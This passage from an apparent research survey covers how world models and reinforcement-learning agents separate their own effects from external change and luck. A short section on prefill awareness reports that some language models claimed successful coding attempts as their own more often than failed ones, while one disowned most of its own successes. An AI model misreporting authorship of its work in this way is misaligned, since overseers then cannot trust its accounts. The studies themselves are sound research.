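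Chen and colleagues then retrained the six models on a wider range of simulated actions, and the path error fell for all of them. For Motus, it fell from 0.055 to 0.029 metres. The added training data contained the same four kinds of non-expert action as the test, so the result shows that models can learn about the kinds of action they are shown, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds.

The test also tracks the gripper rather than the objects it handles. A model could show the arm moving correctly and still show a cup being lifted when the gripper had missed it.

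### Training on comparisons between actions

The remedies differ in how much control they need over the environment. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no new data. Given a recorded action and its outcome, the method looks for a nearby action that would make the model's prediction match that outcome better. Training penalises the model if such alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions.

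In two trained models across four environments, Wang and colleagues found many alternative actions that scored better in the model than the recorded action but ended further from the recorded outcome when run in the simulator. Some of this is expected, because a slightly different action will often reduce a small prediction error, and replaying the recorded action reaches the recorded outcome by definition. But they also found such alternatives among actions less similar to the recorded one, and the simulated results of those were even further off.

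With the added penalty, planning success improved in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on a strict version of TwoRoom, where Sensorimotor World Model's success rate rose from 82.0% to 95.8%. The researchers tuned the new method's settings for each environment. They repeated the planning with different random seeds but not the training, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance in training.

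The same search can guide data collection. Starting with 5% of the original data on two tasks, Wang and colleagues carried out the alternatives that the model wrongly rated as better and added the true results to the training set. This improved planning more than adding results from the same number of random changes of the same size from the same starting states.

### Adding noise to the robot's actions

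*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) introduces AFFECT, which varies a robot's actions by adding random noise to its arm's commands during data collection. A policy trained on human play controls the arm as it handles objects on a table, and the system records the noise it adds. AFFECT smooths the noise over time because independent noise at each step would mostly cancel out and leave the arm trembling in place.

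Training then compares how recorded and generated videos vary with the noise. Let u be the noise, centred on zero, and f a measurable feature of the video, such as the amount of change in one part of the internal image code. The method penalises the square of

E[u × f(recorded video)] − E[u × f(generated video)].

If the feature really changes by β per unit of noise and the model makes it change by β̂, this difference equals σ²(β − β̂), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The penalty is the square of this difference, so a model that ignores the action (β̂ = 0) receives a penalty of σ⁴β². The penalty is the same for a model that responds twice as strongly as it should, and four times as large for one that responds with the correct strength but in the wrong direction. Rewarding a model only for producing different videos under different actions would not penalise overreaction in this way.

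To test the result, the researchers ran several robot policies both in the world model and on the robot itself, then correlated the two sets of success rates.

| Robot | DreamDojo | DreamDojo with AFFECT | Cosmos3 | Cosmos3 with AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e arm (simulated) | 0.451 | 0.686 | 0.091 | 0.334 |
| Franka arm, DROID set-up | 0.468 | 0.790 | 0.425 | 0.583 |
| ALOHA-2, two arms | 0.325 | 0.490 | 0.298 | 0.694 |

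The models without AFFECT trained on the same noisy data, so the gains come from the added penalty rather than from the noise alone. In another control, the researchers shuffled the noise records between episodes, which broke the link between each disturbance and its result. The penalty then made the generated video worse than using no penalty.

The individual correlations are uncertain because each rests on eight pairs of success rates, from four policy checkpoints on two tasks with 12 episodes per combination. A 95% confidence interval around 0.790 would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. The improvement in all six cases is more persuasive than the size of any one improvement. Planning also improved. On the simulated arm, choosing among proposed actions at random succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% using DreamDojo and 68.3% using DreamDojo with AFFECT.

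### Trying several actions from one state

A simulator allows a more direct comparison because it can run two different actions from exactly the same state. Chen and colleagues used such pairs to train a model to reproduce the difference between the two outcomes. In a test on ten tasks, training on a wider range of actions reduced the path error from 0.031 to 0.020 metres. Adding the paired comparison reduced it to 0.018, and also training the model's internal features to predict the gripper's movement reduced it to 0.014.

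They then trained robot policies inside the full system. On four real tasks, these policies succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than policies trained in a rival world model. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so the gaps amount to three to six successes. The rival model was also trained only on expert demonstrations, so the gains could come from the new training signals, the wider data, or both.

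*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to Minecraft, where a player can combine nine movements with five camera controls. The base model had trouble looking up while walking, a combination that was rare in its training data. The system runs 32 copies of the game. At intervals, it tries eight randomly chosen actions from the current state of each copy, measures how badly the model predicts each result, and keeps one for training. It keeps easier actions for visually difficult scenes and harder actions for simple scenes, because always choosing the hardest case made training unstable. The counterfactual part of the training teaches the model to move its predictions towards the true outcome and away from the most similar-looking outcome of another action from the same state.

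On a set of difficult scenes, the base model's videos matched the full combination of movement and camera control with an accuracy of 0.240. Training on randomly collected game data raised this to 0.356, actively choosing the data raised it to 0.393, and adding the counterfactual comparisons raised it to 0.425. The random data produced 63% of the total improvement. The final model still got the combined action wrong more than half the time, on sequences in which the actions changed more often than in training.

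### Missing coverage and hidden common causes

A model can mispredict an action's effect because of missing coverage in its training data (a failure of positivity) or a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome (a confounder). The errors can look the same but need different remedies.

Suppose an operator teaches a robot to open drawers, half of which are locked. The operator can see the locks, which the robot's camera does not capture, and pulls only unlocked drawers, so every pull in the log opens a drawer. A model trained on this log learns that pulling always works, although it would work only half the time on a drawer chosen at random. This error is not due to poor coverage, since the log contains many pulls and many drawers left alone.

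This model would do well on a sensitivity test, since its prediction changes completely depending on whether the robot pulls. It would also avoid Wang and colleagues' penalty, because "pull" is already the action that best predicts the outcome for every recorded opening. Their analysis relies on the model's inputs containing enough information to determine the outcome, and this model's inputs do not.

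| Test | Missing coverage | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on further demonstrations | Misses it | Misses it |
| Sensitivity to the supplied action | Can reveal a weak response, but not whether it is wrong | Can miss it, because the response may be too strong |
| New goals with the true state supplied | Detects it | Mostly excludes it by design |
| Replaying chosen actions in a simulator | Detects it | Detects it if the simulator contains one |
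| Comparing responses to recorded random noise | Detects it close to the usual actions | Detects it close to the usual actions |

The last two tests can detect either problem but do not show which one is present. One way to find out is to give the model everything the demonstrator could see. If a hidden lock caused the error, the model will improve once its input includes the lock. If the log lacks certain actions, the extra information will not help and may make the problem worse by helping the model predict the demonstrator's choice more accurately.

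Most of these studies address coverage. AnyGoal measures it explicitly, and WorldEcho and OnlineWM add actions that were rare or absent. None of them varies what the demonstrator knows. *Learning What Actions Change* acknowledges that the demonstrator's extra knowledge is a problem in its own data. The policy that collected the data received every camera view and the robot's joint positions, while the world model received only its own frames, so the intended command could reflect parts of the scene that were hidden from the model.

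Recorded noise can also help with this. Suppose an object moves a distance of A + h, where A is the push and h is +1 or −1 depending on a slope that only the policy observes. The policy chooses a push of h, and the system adds noise with a variance of 0.25 to give A. The true effect of one extra unit of push is 1, but a straight line fitted to pushes and distances estimates it as 1 + 1/1.25 = 1.8, because pushes tend to be stronger on slopes that help. The noise is independent of the slope, and distance changes with it at a rate of exactly 1. A penalty that compares responses to the noise therefore pulls the model towards the correct effect, as an instrumental variable would.

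Without that penalty, noise in the training data would reduce the error but not remove it. With a noise variance of 4, the fitted slope would still be 1.2. AFFECT minimises its penalty together with the ordinary prediction error, so the trained model could end up between the two answers. The experiments did not vary the information available to the policy, so they do not show how much of AFFECT's gain came from correcting a hidden common cause.

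### Beyond simulators and tabletops

Replaying an action requires restoring the earlier state. A recommender, for example, cannot return a reader to the morning before an article appeared and show a different one. Adding random noise to actions and recording it is easier to apply in such settings, because it needs only one run from each situation, and a recommender can randomise some of what it shows. But where only small random changes are safe, they provide little evidence about the effects of large ones.

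The tests also cover only short periods and a fixed set of actions. AnyGoal's planners look 25 steps ahead, and OnlineWM's test videos last about three seconds. An agent that sends an email may affect what someone does a week later, in a way nobody listed in advance. Chen and colleagues leave long interactions, other kinds of robot and open-world environments to future work.

Other people and machines are also mostly absent from these tests. In Push-T, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a model can predict the block's movement correctly without distinguishing the agent's effects from other causes.

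## Experiments on separating self-caused from external change

When other things move too, an agent has to work out how much of each change it caused. Animals face the same problem. In the 1950s the physiologist Erich von Holst named the sensory input caused by an animal's own actions *reafference* and the input with external causes *exafference*. If you shake a branch, the feeling in your hand is reafference, but if the wind shakes the branch while you hold it, the feeling is exafference, even though it comes from the same receptors.

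A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns to compensate for the moving stripes. When the fly turns by itself in a stationary cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but it does not correct for them. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes, and the fly then spun whenever it moved by itself. The usual explanation is that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, and uses it to predict what the movement will feel or look like. The animal discounts the predicted part and treats the rest as external. With the head rotated, the prediction has the wrong sign, so the correction adds to the turn.

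This explanation does not cover how the animal learns the prediction, since the animal only ever senses self-caused and external changes mixed together. In *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, Wilkins and Stathis (2023) discuss a two-legged robot that learned to predict its own movements on flat ground, where little else was happening. Its model treated the pull of gravity as an effect of walking, so its predictions would be wrong on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

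### Subtracting what happens when the agent does nothing

Wilkins and Stathis use a do-nothing action, written ∅, as the counterfactual baseline. If x is the current observation and X′ the next one, then

self-caused change = E[X′ | x, do(a)] − E[X′ | x, do(∅)]

external change = E[X′ | x, do(∅)] − x.

Suppose a current carries a boat 2 metres downstream each second, and rowing alone would move it 2 metres upstream in the same time. The boat stays where it is because the external change of −2 metres and the self-caused change of +2 metres add up to zero.

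The method has four steps:

1. The agent acts, sometimes doing nothing, and records what it observes before and after.
2. A network f(x, a) learns to predict the total change.
3. Feeding the network ∅ instead of the real action gives the external change, f(x, ∅).
4. Subtracting gives the self-caused change, f(x, a) − f(x, ∅).

The two estimates add up to f(x, a), and training compares only that sum with what happened. An incorrect split therefore doesn't increase the loss on steps where the agent acted. Training corrects f(x, ∅) only on steps where the agent did nothing, so the method needs positivity, meaning some chance of inaction in every state. If the rower never rests in a strong current, the network has to extrapolate how far the boat would have drifted.

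Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Doing nothing | Self-caused change | External change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a cart | Apply no force | Change in velocity from a push | Gravity and existing motion |
| Freeway: a chicken crosses a road | Stand still | The chicken's movement | Passing cars |
| Artificial Ape: look around a 3D scene | Keep the view still | Shift in the view when the agent turns | Moving cubes and a turning platform |

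In Cartpole, the network recovered both parts, including the constant effect of gravity that the walking robot had misattributed. In Freeway, its image of the self-caused change showed the chicken, and its image of the external change showed the cars. The hardest case was in Artificial Ape, when the agent and its platform turned in opposite directions and the two shifts largely cancelled, as in the boat example. The network still separated them, though the platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next. The evidence from Freeway and Artificial Ape consists of example images rather than error scores, so it shows that the network can separate the two kinds of change but not how accurately.

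The method also measures an action's effects only one step ahead. In Cartpole, a push changes the cart's velocity at once but its position only on the next step. The method counts that movement as external because it comes from existing velocity. An agent that added up its self-caused changes in position would conclude that it had never moved the cart. Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing the effects of an action followed by several null actions with those of null actions throughout, but leave this to future work.

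### When there is no neutral action

A designer has to choose the null action by hand. Standing still is an obvious choice for the chicken, but other systems have no obvious equivalent. A hovering drone's self-caused change, for example, depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means switching off the motors, the drone would fall about 5 metres in the first second, so its self-caused change is about 5 metres of lift. If doing nothing means leaving the controls as they are, the self-caused change is zero. A recommender app always has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in place of a null action.

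Corcoll and Vicente, in earlier work on the effects of actions, objected that doing nothing has effects too. Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment by definition. That is consistent, but it makes the split depend on a convention. The convention does no harm in planning, because the baseline cancels when an agent compares two actions:

[f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)] − [f(x, b) − f(x, ∅)] = f(x, a) − f(x, b).

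It matters when someone asks how much the agent has changed, because the answer then depends on the baseline.

A real null action is not enough to separate self-caused from external change if the agent's action alters how external forces work. Wilkins and Stathis assume that the external change would be the same whatever the agent did. Suppose a boat moves 5 metres only when its sail is up and the wind is blowing. Subtracting the movement without the sail attributes all 5 metres to the sailor, but subtracting the movement without wind attributes the same 5 metres to the wind. Because the movement requires both, subtraction can't divide it between them.

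### Keeping only what reveals the action

Another family of methods uses no baseline and instead identifies which features of the world respond to the agent at all. These methods train a network on the inverse-dynamics task described earlier, inferring an action from its outcome. To infer which action came between two observations, the network must represent whatever the action changed, but the task doesn't require it to represent features the agent doesn't affect, such as clouds.

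Han and Yilmaz (2026), in *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, added this task to DreamerV2, a world model that normally learns only by predicting images. They trained policies to copy demonstrations of eight tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, then refined the policies inside the world model. Before refinement, the policies did better than those trained with the ordinary world model on seven of the eight tasks. After refinement, they succeeded 92.8% of the time, against 79.8% with the ordinary model. These gains show that information about actions helps control, but they are weak evidence of separation because the tabletop had no other agents or moving background to separate out.

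Predicting a single action can also leave out too much. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step left, step right or stay. A network could work out each move perfectly from the robot's position modulo 3, and so treat positions 2, 5 and 8 as the same place. But it then couldn't distinguish moving three places to the right from staying still. Multi-step inverse models therefore use observations further apart.

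Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave this idea a formal setting. They divide the state into an *endogenous* part s, which the agent can affect, and an *exogenous* part e, which it cannot:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e).

For someone walking in a park, the endogenous state s is the walker's position, while the exogenous state e includes the ducks, the sunlight and the ripples on the pond. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm learns to tell from an observation which sequence of actions led to it. The ducks carry no information about that, so the algorithm ignores them. Efroni and colleagues prove that it recovers the endogenous state when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, and show that many earlier methods fail in this setting. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a simple example where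 AC-State, a later multi-step method, also fails.

The formula also rules out any influence of e on s. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that this is stricter than an earlier definition of exogenous state. If a duck can trip the walker, the duck no longer counts as exogenous, even though the walker does not control it.

### Losing the traffic light

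An agent can depend on things it cannot control. For a self-driving car, the state divides in two ways:

| | Matters for the task | Does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| The car can change it | Its speed and position | The angle of its sun visor |
| The car cannot change it | The traffic light | The clouds |

Features chosen only for controllability would omit a traffic light, which the car does not control. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that the inverse-dynamics objective, which trains a representation to predict the action from consecutive observations, allows this omission even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well does not fix this. A car waiting at a red light and a car waiting at a green light may have the same reward,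 and in both cases the next observation shows whether the car drove off. A representation that merges the two situations can therefore meet both requirements perfectly and still lack the information a policy needs to decide when to go.

Rakelly and colleagues also prove that a representation trained to predict its own future from the present and the action is sufficient for any reward. But it keeps everything that is predictable, including information irrelevant to the task.

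Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, sort information into the four types in the table and keep only what is both controllable and relevant to reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that the method separates relevant from irrelevant information but tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that affect reward. Denoised MDPs performed moderately well with visual distractions, and their results varied more than those of other methods. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also uses only the controllable part for control. It copes with irrelevant background pixels, but the paper reports that it could not handle something blocking the view of the task.

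*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the two reward-relevant groups must together predict the reward, so the model can represent a traffic light, which affects the reward but is outside the agent's control. On tasks without distractions, the normalised score was 0.199, 14% above that of the original world model. Changing the background mostly did not affect the reward-relevant groups. Rakelly and colleagues' proof still applies to the reward signal, though, because a model that predicts the current reward may still discard a light that matters only later.

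### Mistaking the cause of an action for its effect

The same light can cause the opposite error. Suppose a dashboard camera records the road but not the traffic light. The driver brakes when the light turns red, and the crossing traffic then starts to move. In the log, crossing traffic starts after 90% of the moments when the driver brakes and 10% of those when the driver does not. The do-nothing method would subtract the second rate from the first and attribute an 80-point effect to braking. The real effect is close to zero, because the light prompted both. Wilkins and Stathis exclude this failure of exchangeability by assuming that an agent acts only on what it currently observes, and that the model sees the same observation.

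Recording the traffic light would correct the subtraction, but it can make an inverse model's features misleading. A network trained to infer whether the driver braked can use the light as a cue, and its features will then include the light because it predicts braking. Anyone who reads those features as a list of what the car controls will wrongly include the traffic signals.

Much of the theory sets this problem aside. For instance, *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whoever generated the data chose actions without regard to the exogenous state. Competent drivers violate that assumption at every junction. Random actions would satisfy it, but nobody can randomise the actions in existing videos.

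### Reading a moving background as an action

Most video has no record of actions, so *latent action models* are designed to infer them. One network compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code. A second network receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. If the agent causes most of the change, the code should come to represent its action. Developers can then use the codes to train robot policies and world models on unlabelled video.

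*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear latent action model. When the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore records the largest changes, regardless of what caused them. Suppose a robot's arm contributes a variance of 1 to the image and a passing crowd contributes 4, in different parts of the picture. If the code can hold only one number, following the crowd leaves an error of 1, while following the arm leaves an error of 4, so training produces a code that follows the crowd. The paper also finds that correlation between observations and actions makes the code capture less of the controllable change, so data from more random behaviour works better.

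Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this with four simulated bodies learning to run, hop or walk. They put moving videos behind the bodies, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. LAPO, a widely copied latent action model, learned poor codes under these conditions. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reported that, in a similar set-up, LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 with all three distractions. First dividing the scene into objects improved on LAPO's performance by about half in both conditions.

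Nikulin and colleagues redesigned LAPO so that a simple linear readout could recover the true actions eight times as accurately. Part of the gain came from enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A code that large can hold both the action and the background, so the better readout does not mean the model had separated them. Policies trained on the new codes at best doubled LAPO's performance. Giving the model the true actions for 2.5% of the data during training helped more, improving performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. The resulting policies reached 44% of the score of a policy trained with every action labelled.

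A few action labels can help so much because the video alone may not determine which changes the agent caused. If two people dance in front of a camera, nothing in the pixels marks one of them as the agent. *Segment to Focus* (2026) tries to solve this without action labels during the main training, but any such method needs some other information about where the agent is.

Lee and colleagues identified another reason for the contamination. The second network must reproduce the whole next frame, including external changes it cannot predict, and the code is its only source of information about those changes. They proved that in the linear model, when external changes vary in every direction of the image, the best possible code always contains some of that information.

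A swap experiment tested whether a trained model's code for the change between two frames represented only movement. It used pairs of videos in which different robots made the same movement, and treated the robot's appearance as the external factor. The code was computed from robot A's first frame and robot B's second frame, and the model then used it to continue from robot A's first frame. A code for movement alone would have produced robot A in its new position, but the output looked like robot B. Image quality measured against robot A's true next frame fell by 7.3 decibels, which corresponds to about five times the squared error. When the output was compared with robot B's next frame instead, quality was only 1.9 decibels below the model's normal reconstruction of robot B. The code therefore contained the appearance of the next frame as well as the movement.

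### Words put in a language model's mouth

For a language model, the closest counterpart is distinguishing its own words from words somebody else inserted. Developers can write part of a model's reply, a technique called *prefilling*, and the model continues as if the words were its own.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how language models judge whether they meant to produce an output. Anthropic's Claude models read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and were asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the answer with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said the word was an accident.

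Lindsey then repeated the test but changed the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. He found the pattern associated with bread by comparing activations when the model was about to discuss bread with those for other words. He added that pattern to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model became more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why the word had occurred to it.

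In controls across the 50 pairs of sentences and words, neither adding the pattern for an unrelated word nor adding the bread pattern after the answer had the same effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on what its activations had represented before the word appeared, not just on rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" fitted. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and only when Lindsey changed layers around the middle of the network.

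G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. After the model had answered, they replaced its stored representation of the question with one that matched the inserted text. For four of the five topics tested, the probability that the model reported an insertion fell from over 50% to below 1%. This mechanism was separate from the model's greater confidence when continuing its own text, so a model can react to unfamiliar text without being able to report it.

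These abilities are unreliable. When Lindsey asked models whether he had added a concept to their activations, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, though it never reported one in the 100 trials where he had added none. He used only one or a few wordings per experiment, and altering activations puts models in a situation they do not encounter in normal use.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise text they didn't write, without altering activations. They found harmless questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on whether they appeared in its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn.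 It never disowned its own text. A more explicit prompt raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%. The model disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier turns described serious misconduct, but the test included no examples of its own misconduct for comparison, so it may have been rejecting the behaviour rather than recognising that it hadn't written the text.

Reliably recognising its own output would help a model avoid self-delusion, since it needs to know which words it chose in order to stop treating them as evidence. But recognition alone would not show what effect those words had. For example, an agent may recognise an email as its own and still not know whether the customer would have paid without it.

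Models' judgements of authorship can also depend on whether an attempt succeeded. In records of coding tasks, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly every attempt, including most of its own successes.

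## Crediting actions when outcomes depend partly on luck

Even when an agent can tell which changes in one observation it caused, it still has to work out which of its actions deserve credit for a result that comes much later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its *return*, the total reward it collects over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The return depends on the agent's choices, but also on dice, teammates and equipment faults. A poor decision can therefore produce a high return, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

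Simple learning methods do not separate an action's effect from luck. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, makes each action in an episode more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because a teammate is excellent. REINFORCE would make all of Alice's actions in the game more likely, including her mistakes.

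The error from luck shrinks with more data, unlike the error from confounding. Alice gets strong teammates as often when she plays badly as when she plays well, so their effect averages out over many games. But if chance causes most of the variation in returns, an agent may need a huge number of episodes to detect what its actions contributed. Some agents built on language models now draw lasting conclusions from a single run, so averaging cannot help them.

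### Dividing a return into value, skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows how to divide any return exactly into skill and luck. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, V(s) is its expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a there and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice.

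They then treat chance as a second player, "nature", which picks the next state s′ after each of the agent's actions. Nature's advantage is how much better that state is than the average of the states it could have picked:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a].

An action's value is its immediate reward r plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ, so Q(s, a) = r + γE[V(s′) | s, a]. Subtracting V(s) gives the agent's advantage. Adding γB then replaces the expected value of the next state with its actual value:

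A(s, a) + γB(s, a, s′) = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

To get the return, multiply the equation for step t by γ^t and add up all the steps. Every V except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave

return = V(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t A(s_t, a_t) + Σ_t γ^(t+1) B(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)).

The first term is what the agent could expect at the start, the second is the effect of its actions (skill), and the third is the effect of nature's moves (luck).

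Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 1,000 with probability 1/2,000, and the agent buys a ticket half the time. Buying is worth −1 + 1,000/2,000 = −0.5 on average and not buying is worth 0, so the starting value is −0.25. The advantage of buying is −0.5 − (−0.25) = −0.25. Before the draw, a ticket is worth 0.5, so a winning draw adds 1,000 − 0.5 = 999.5 and a losing draw subtracts 0.5.

| What happens | Return | Starting value | Skill | Luck |
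|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and wins | 999 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 999.5 |
| Buys and loses | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Does not buy | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The purchase gets the same negative score whether the ticket wins or loses, because the draw came after the decision.

These scores are relative to the agent's own policy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a door opens, and walking through an open door earns 10. An agent that walks through open doors half the time has a starting value of 2.5. When the door opens and it walks through, its return of 10 consists of 2.5 in starting value, 2.5 in luck and 5 in skill. An agent that always walks through open doors has a starting value of 5, so the same return consists of 5 in starting value, 5 in luck and nothing in skill. The second agent is better, but it scores lower on skill because its choice is no better than its average choice at an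 open door. It scores higher on luck because an open door is worth more to an agent that will use it.

Pan and Schölkopf estimate the three parts from data by fitting them jointly so that they add up to the recorded returns. The agent's advantages must average zero under its policy, and nature's must average zero under the probabilities of the possible next states. They prove that the solution is unique if the behaviour policy gives every possible transition some chance of occurring, which is a form of positivity. The method requires the next-state probabilities but not the behaviour policy's probabilities. In practice, the next-state probabilities come from a learned model of the environment, so errors in that model can make luck look like skill.

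Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In the games without randomness, leaving out the luck term made no difference, as the equation predicts, but also leaving out the skill term made agents do much worse. In the games with randomness, agents did best with both terms, second best without the luck term, and worst with neither. These scores show that the division helps agents learn, but they don't measure how accurately the fitted terms separated skill from luck.

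### Judging an action in hindsight

Alice could judge her own play better after the game, once she knew how good Megan was. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Before the game, Alice would expect an average score of 0, so a win would be 1 better than expected. If she then learns that teams with Megan win 90% of their games, the expected score becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the win is only 0.2 better than expected. Mesnard and colleagues build this correction into training by comparing the return with V(s, Φ), the expected return given the state and information Φ that becomes available later.

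Φ must not reveal which action the agent took. If it included the final score, for example, the expected return would equal the actual return in every game, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent would attribute everything to chance. To prevent this, they train one network to summarise the episode and another to predict the action from the summary. They penalise the first network if its summary makes the action easier to predict.

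In the first test, an agent had to match a number, and random noise affected its reward. Feedback after each attempt mixed information about the noise with information about the action. As the noise increased, ordinary training performed much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. With almost no noise, the new method did slightly worse than ordinary training because its summary still revealed something about the action, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance.

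A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In each episode every apple was worth either 1 or 10, at random, so the total reward from apples varied by much more than the door was worth. The new method learned to fetch the key quickly. A standard method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When every apple was always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

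An earlier approach, *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), asks how likely the action was, given what happened later. If h(a | s, outcome) is that probability and π(a | s) is the policy's original probability of choosing the action, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s).

A ratio of 1 means that the outcome gives no information about whether the agent chose that action (*Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, 2022). In the return-based version, the weight on a return is 1 − π/h (summarised in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

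For a winning lottery ticket, h is 1 because only buyers can win, and π is ½, so buying the ticket gets ½ × 999 = 499.5 in credit. Buying a losing ticket gets ½ × (−1) = −0.5. Averaged over all tickets, the credit is −0.25, the same as the advantage. An agent with enough data would therefore still learn not to buy, but a single winning ticket would make buying look like an excellent decision.

### Replaying an episode with different actions

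Hindsight methods assess one action at a time and treat the agent's later actions as part of what happened to it. This can misrepresent actions that produce a reward only in combination, such as fetching a key and opening a door. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay an episode with different sets of actions changed, then divide the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members.

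They set four criteria for assigning credit:

- An action that had no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that affected the outcome gets some credit.
- An action gets more credit when the alternatives that would have changed the outcome were more likely.
- An action with a larger effect gets more credit, if the baseline is the same.

The *baseline policy* supplies the replacement actions. A simulated alternative works as follows:

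1. Choose which steps of the recorded episode to replace, and start again from the same first state.
2. At a replaced step, draw an action from the baseline policy.
3. At any other step, repeat the recorded action if the simulation is still in the recorded state. Otherwise, let the agent's policy choose.
4. Where state and action both match the record, reuse the recorded result. Otherwise, let the simulator draw a new one.
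5. Subtract the simulated return from the recorded return.

An action's credit is the further drop in return from replacing it, averaged over every possible order of replacing the actions. The credits add up to the difference between the recorded return and the return with every action replaced.

In Li and colleagues' SkillLuck test, the agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss alone determines the reward. A version of the test could have only these two decisions, with the coin toss before the last action. The agent chooses at random, and its own policy is the baseline. In one episode, it takes the skill branch, chooses correctly and earns 1.

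| Actions replaced | Average simulated return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing the first action leaves the agent on the skill branch half the time, where it still earns 1, and moves it to the luck branch half the time, where it earns 0.5 on average. Replacing the first action before the last lowers the average reward by 0.25, and replacing it after the last doesn't change the average reward, so its credit is the average of 0.25 and 0, or 0.125. The last action's credit is the average of 0.50 and 0.25, or 0.375. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero credit, and the first action gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which average to zero.

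Li and colleagues report that no earlier method they compared credited both actions correctly. The ordinary advantage correctly gives the last action on the luck branch no credit, but it also gives the first action no credit, whichever branch it selects, because each branch is worth 0.5 to an agent that chooses at random.

They prove that replacing the original rewards with their credits does not change which policy is best. But their argument for the second criterion has a gap, because gains and losses can cancel. If the chosen action yields a reward of 1 and two equally likely alternatives yield 0 and 2, a baseline that chooses among all three at random also averages 1. The action then gets zero credit, although the choice clearly affected the outcome.

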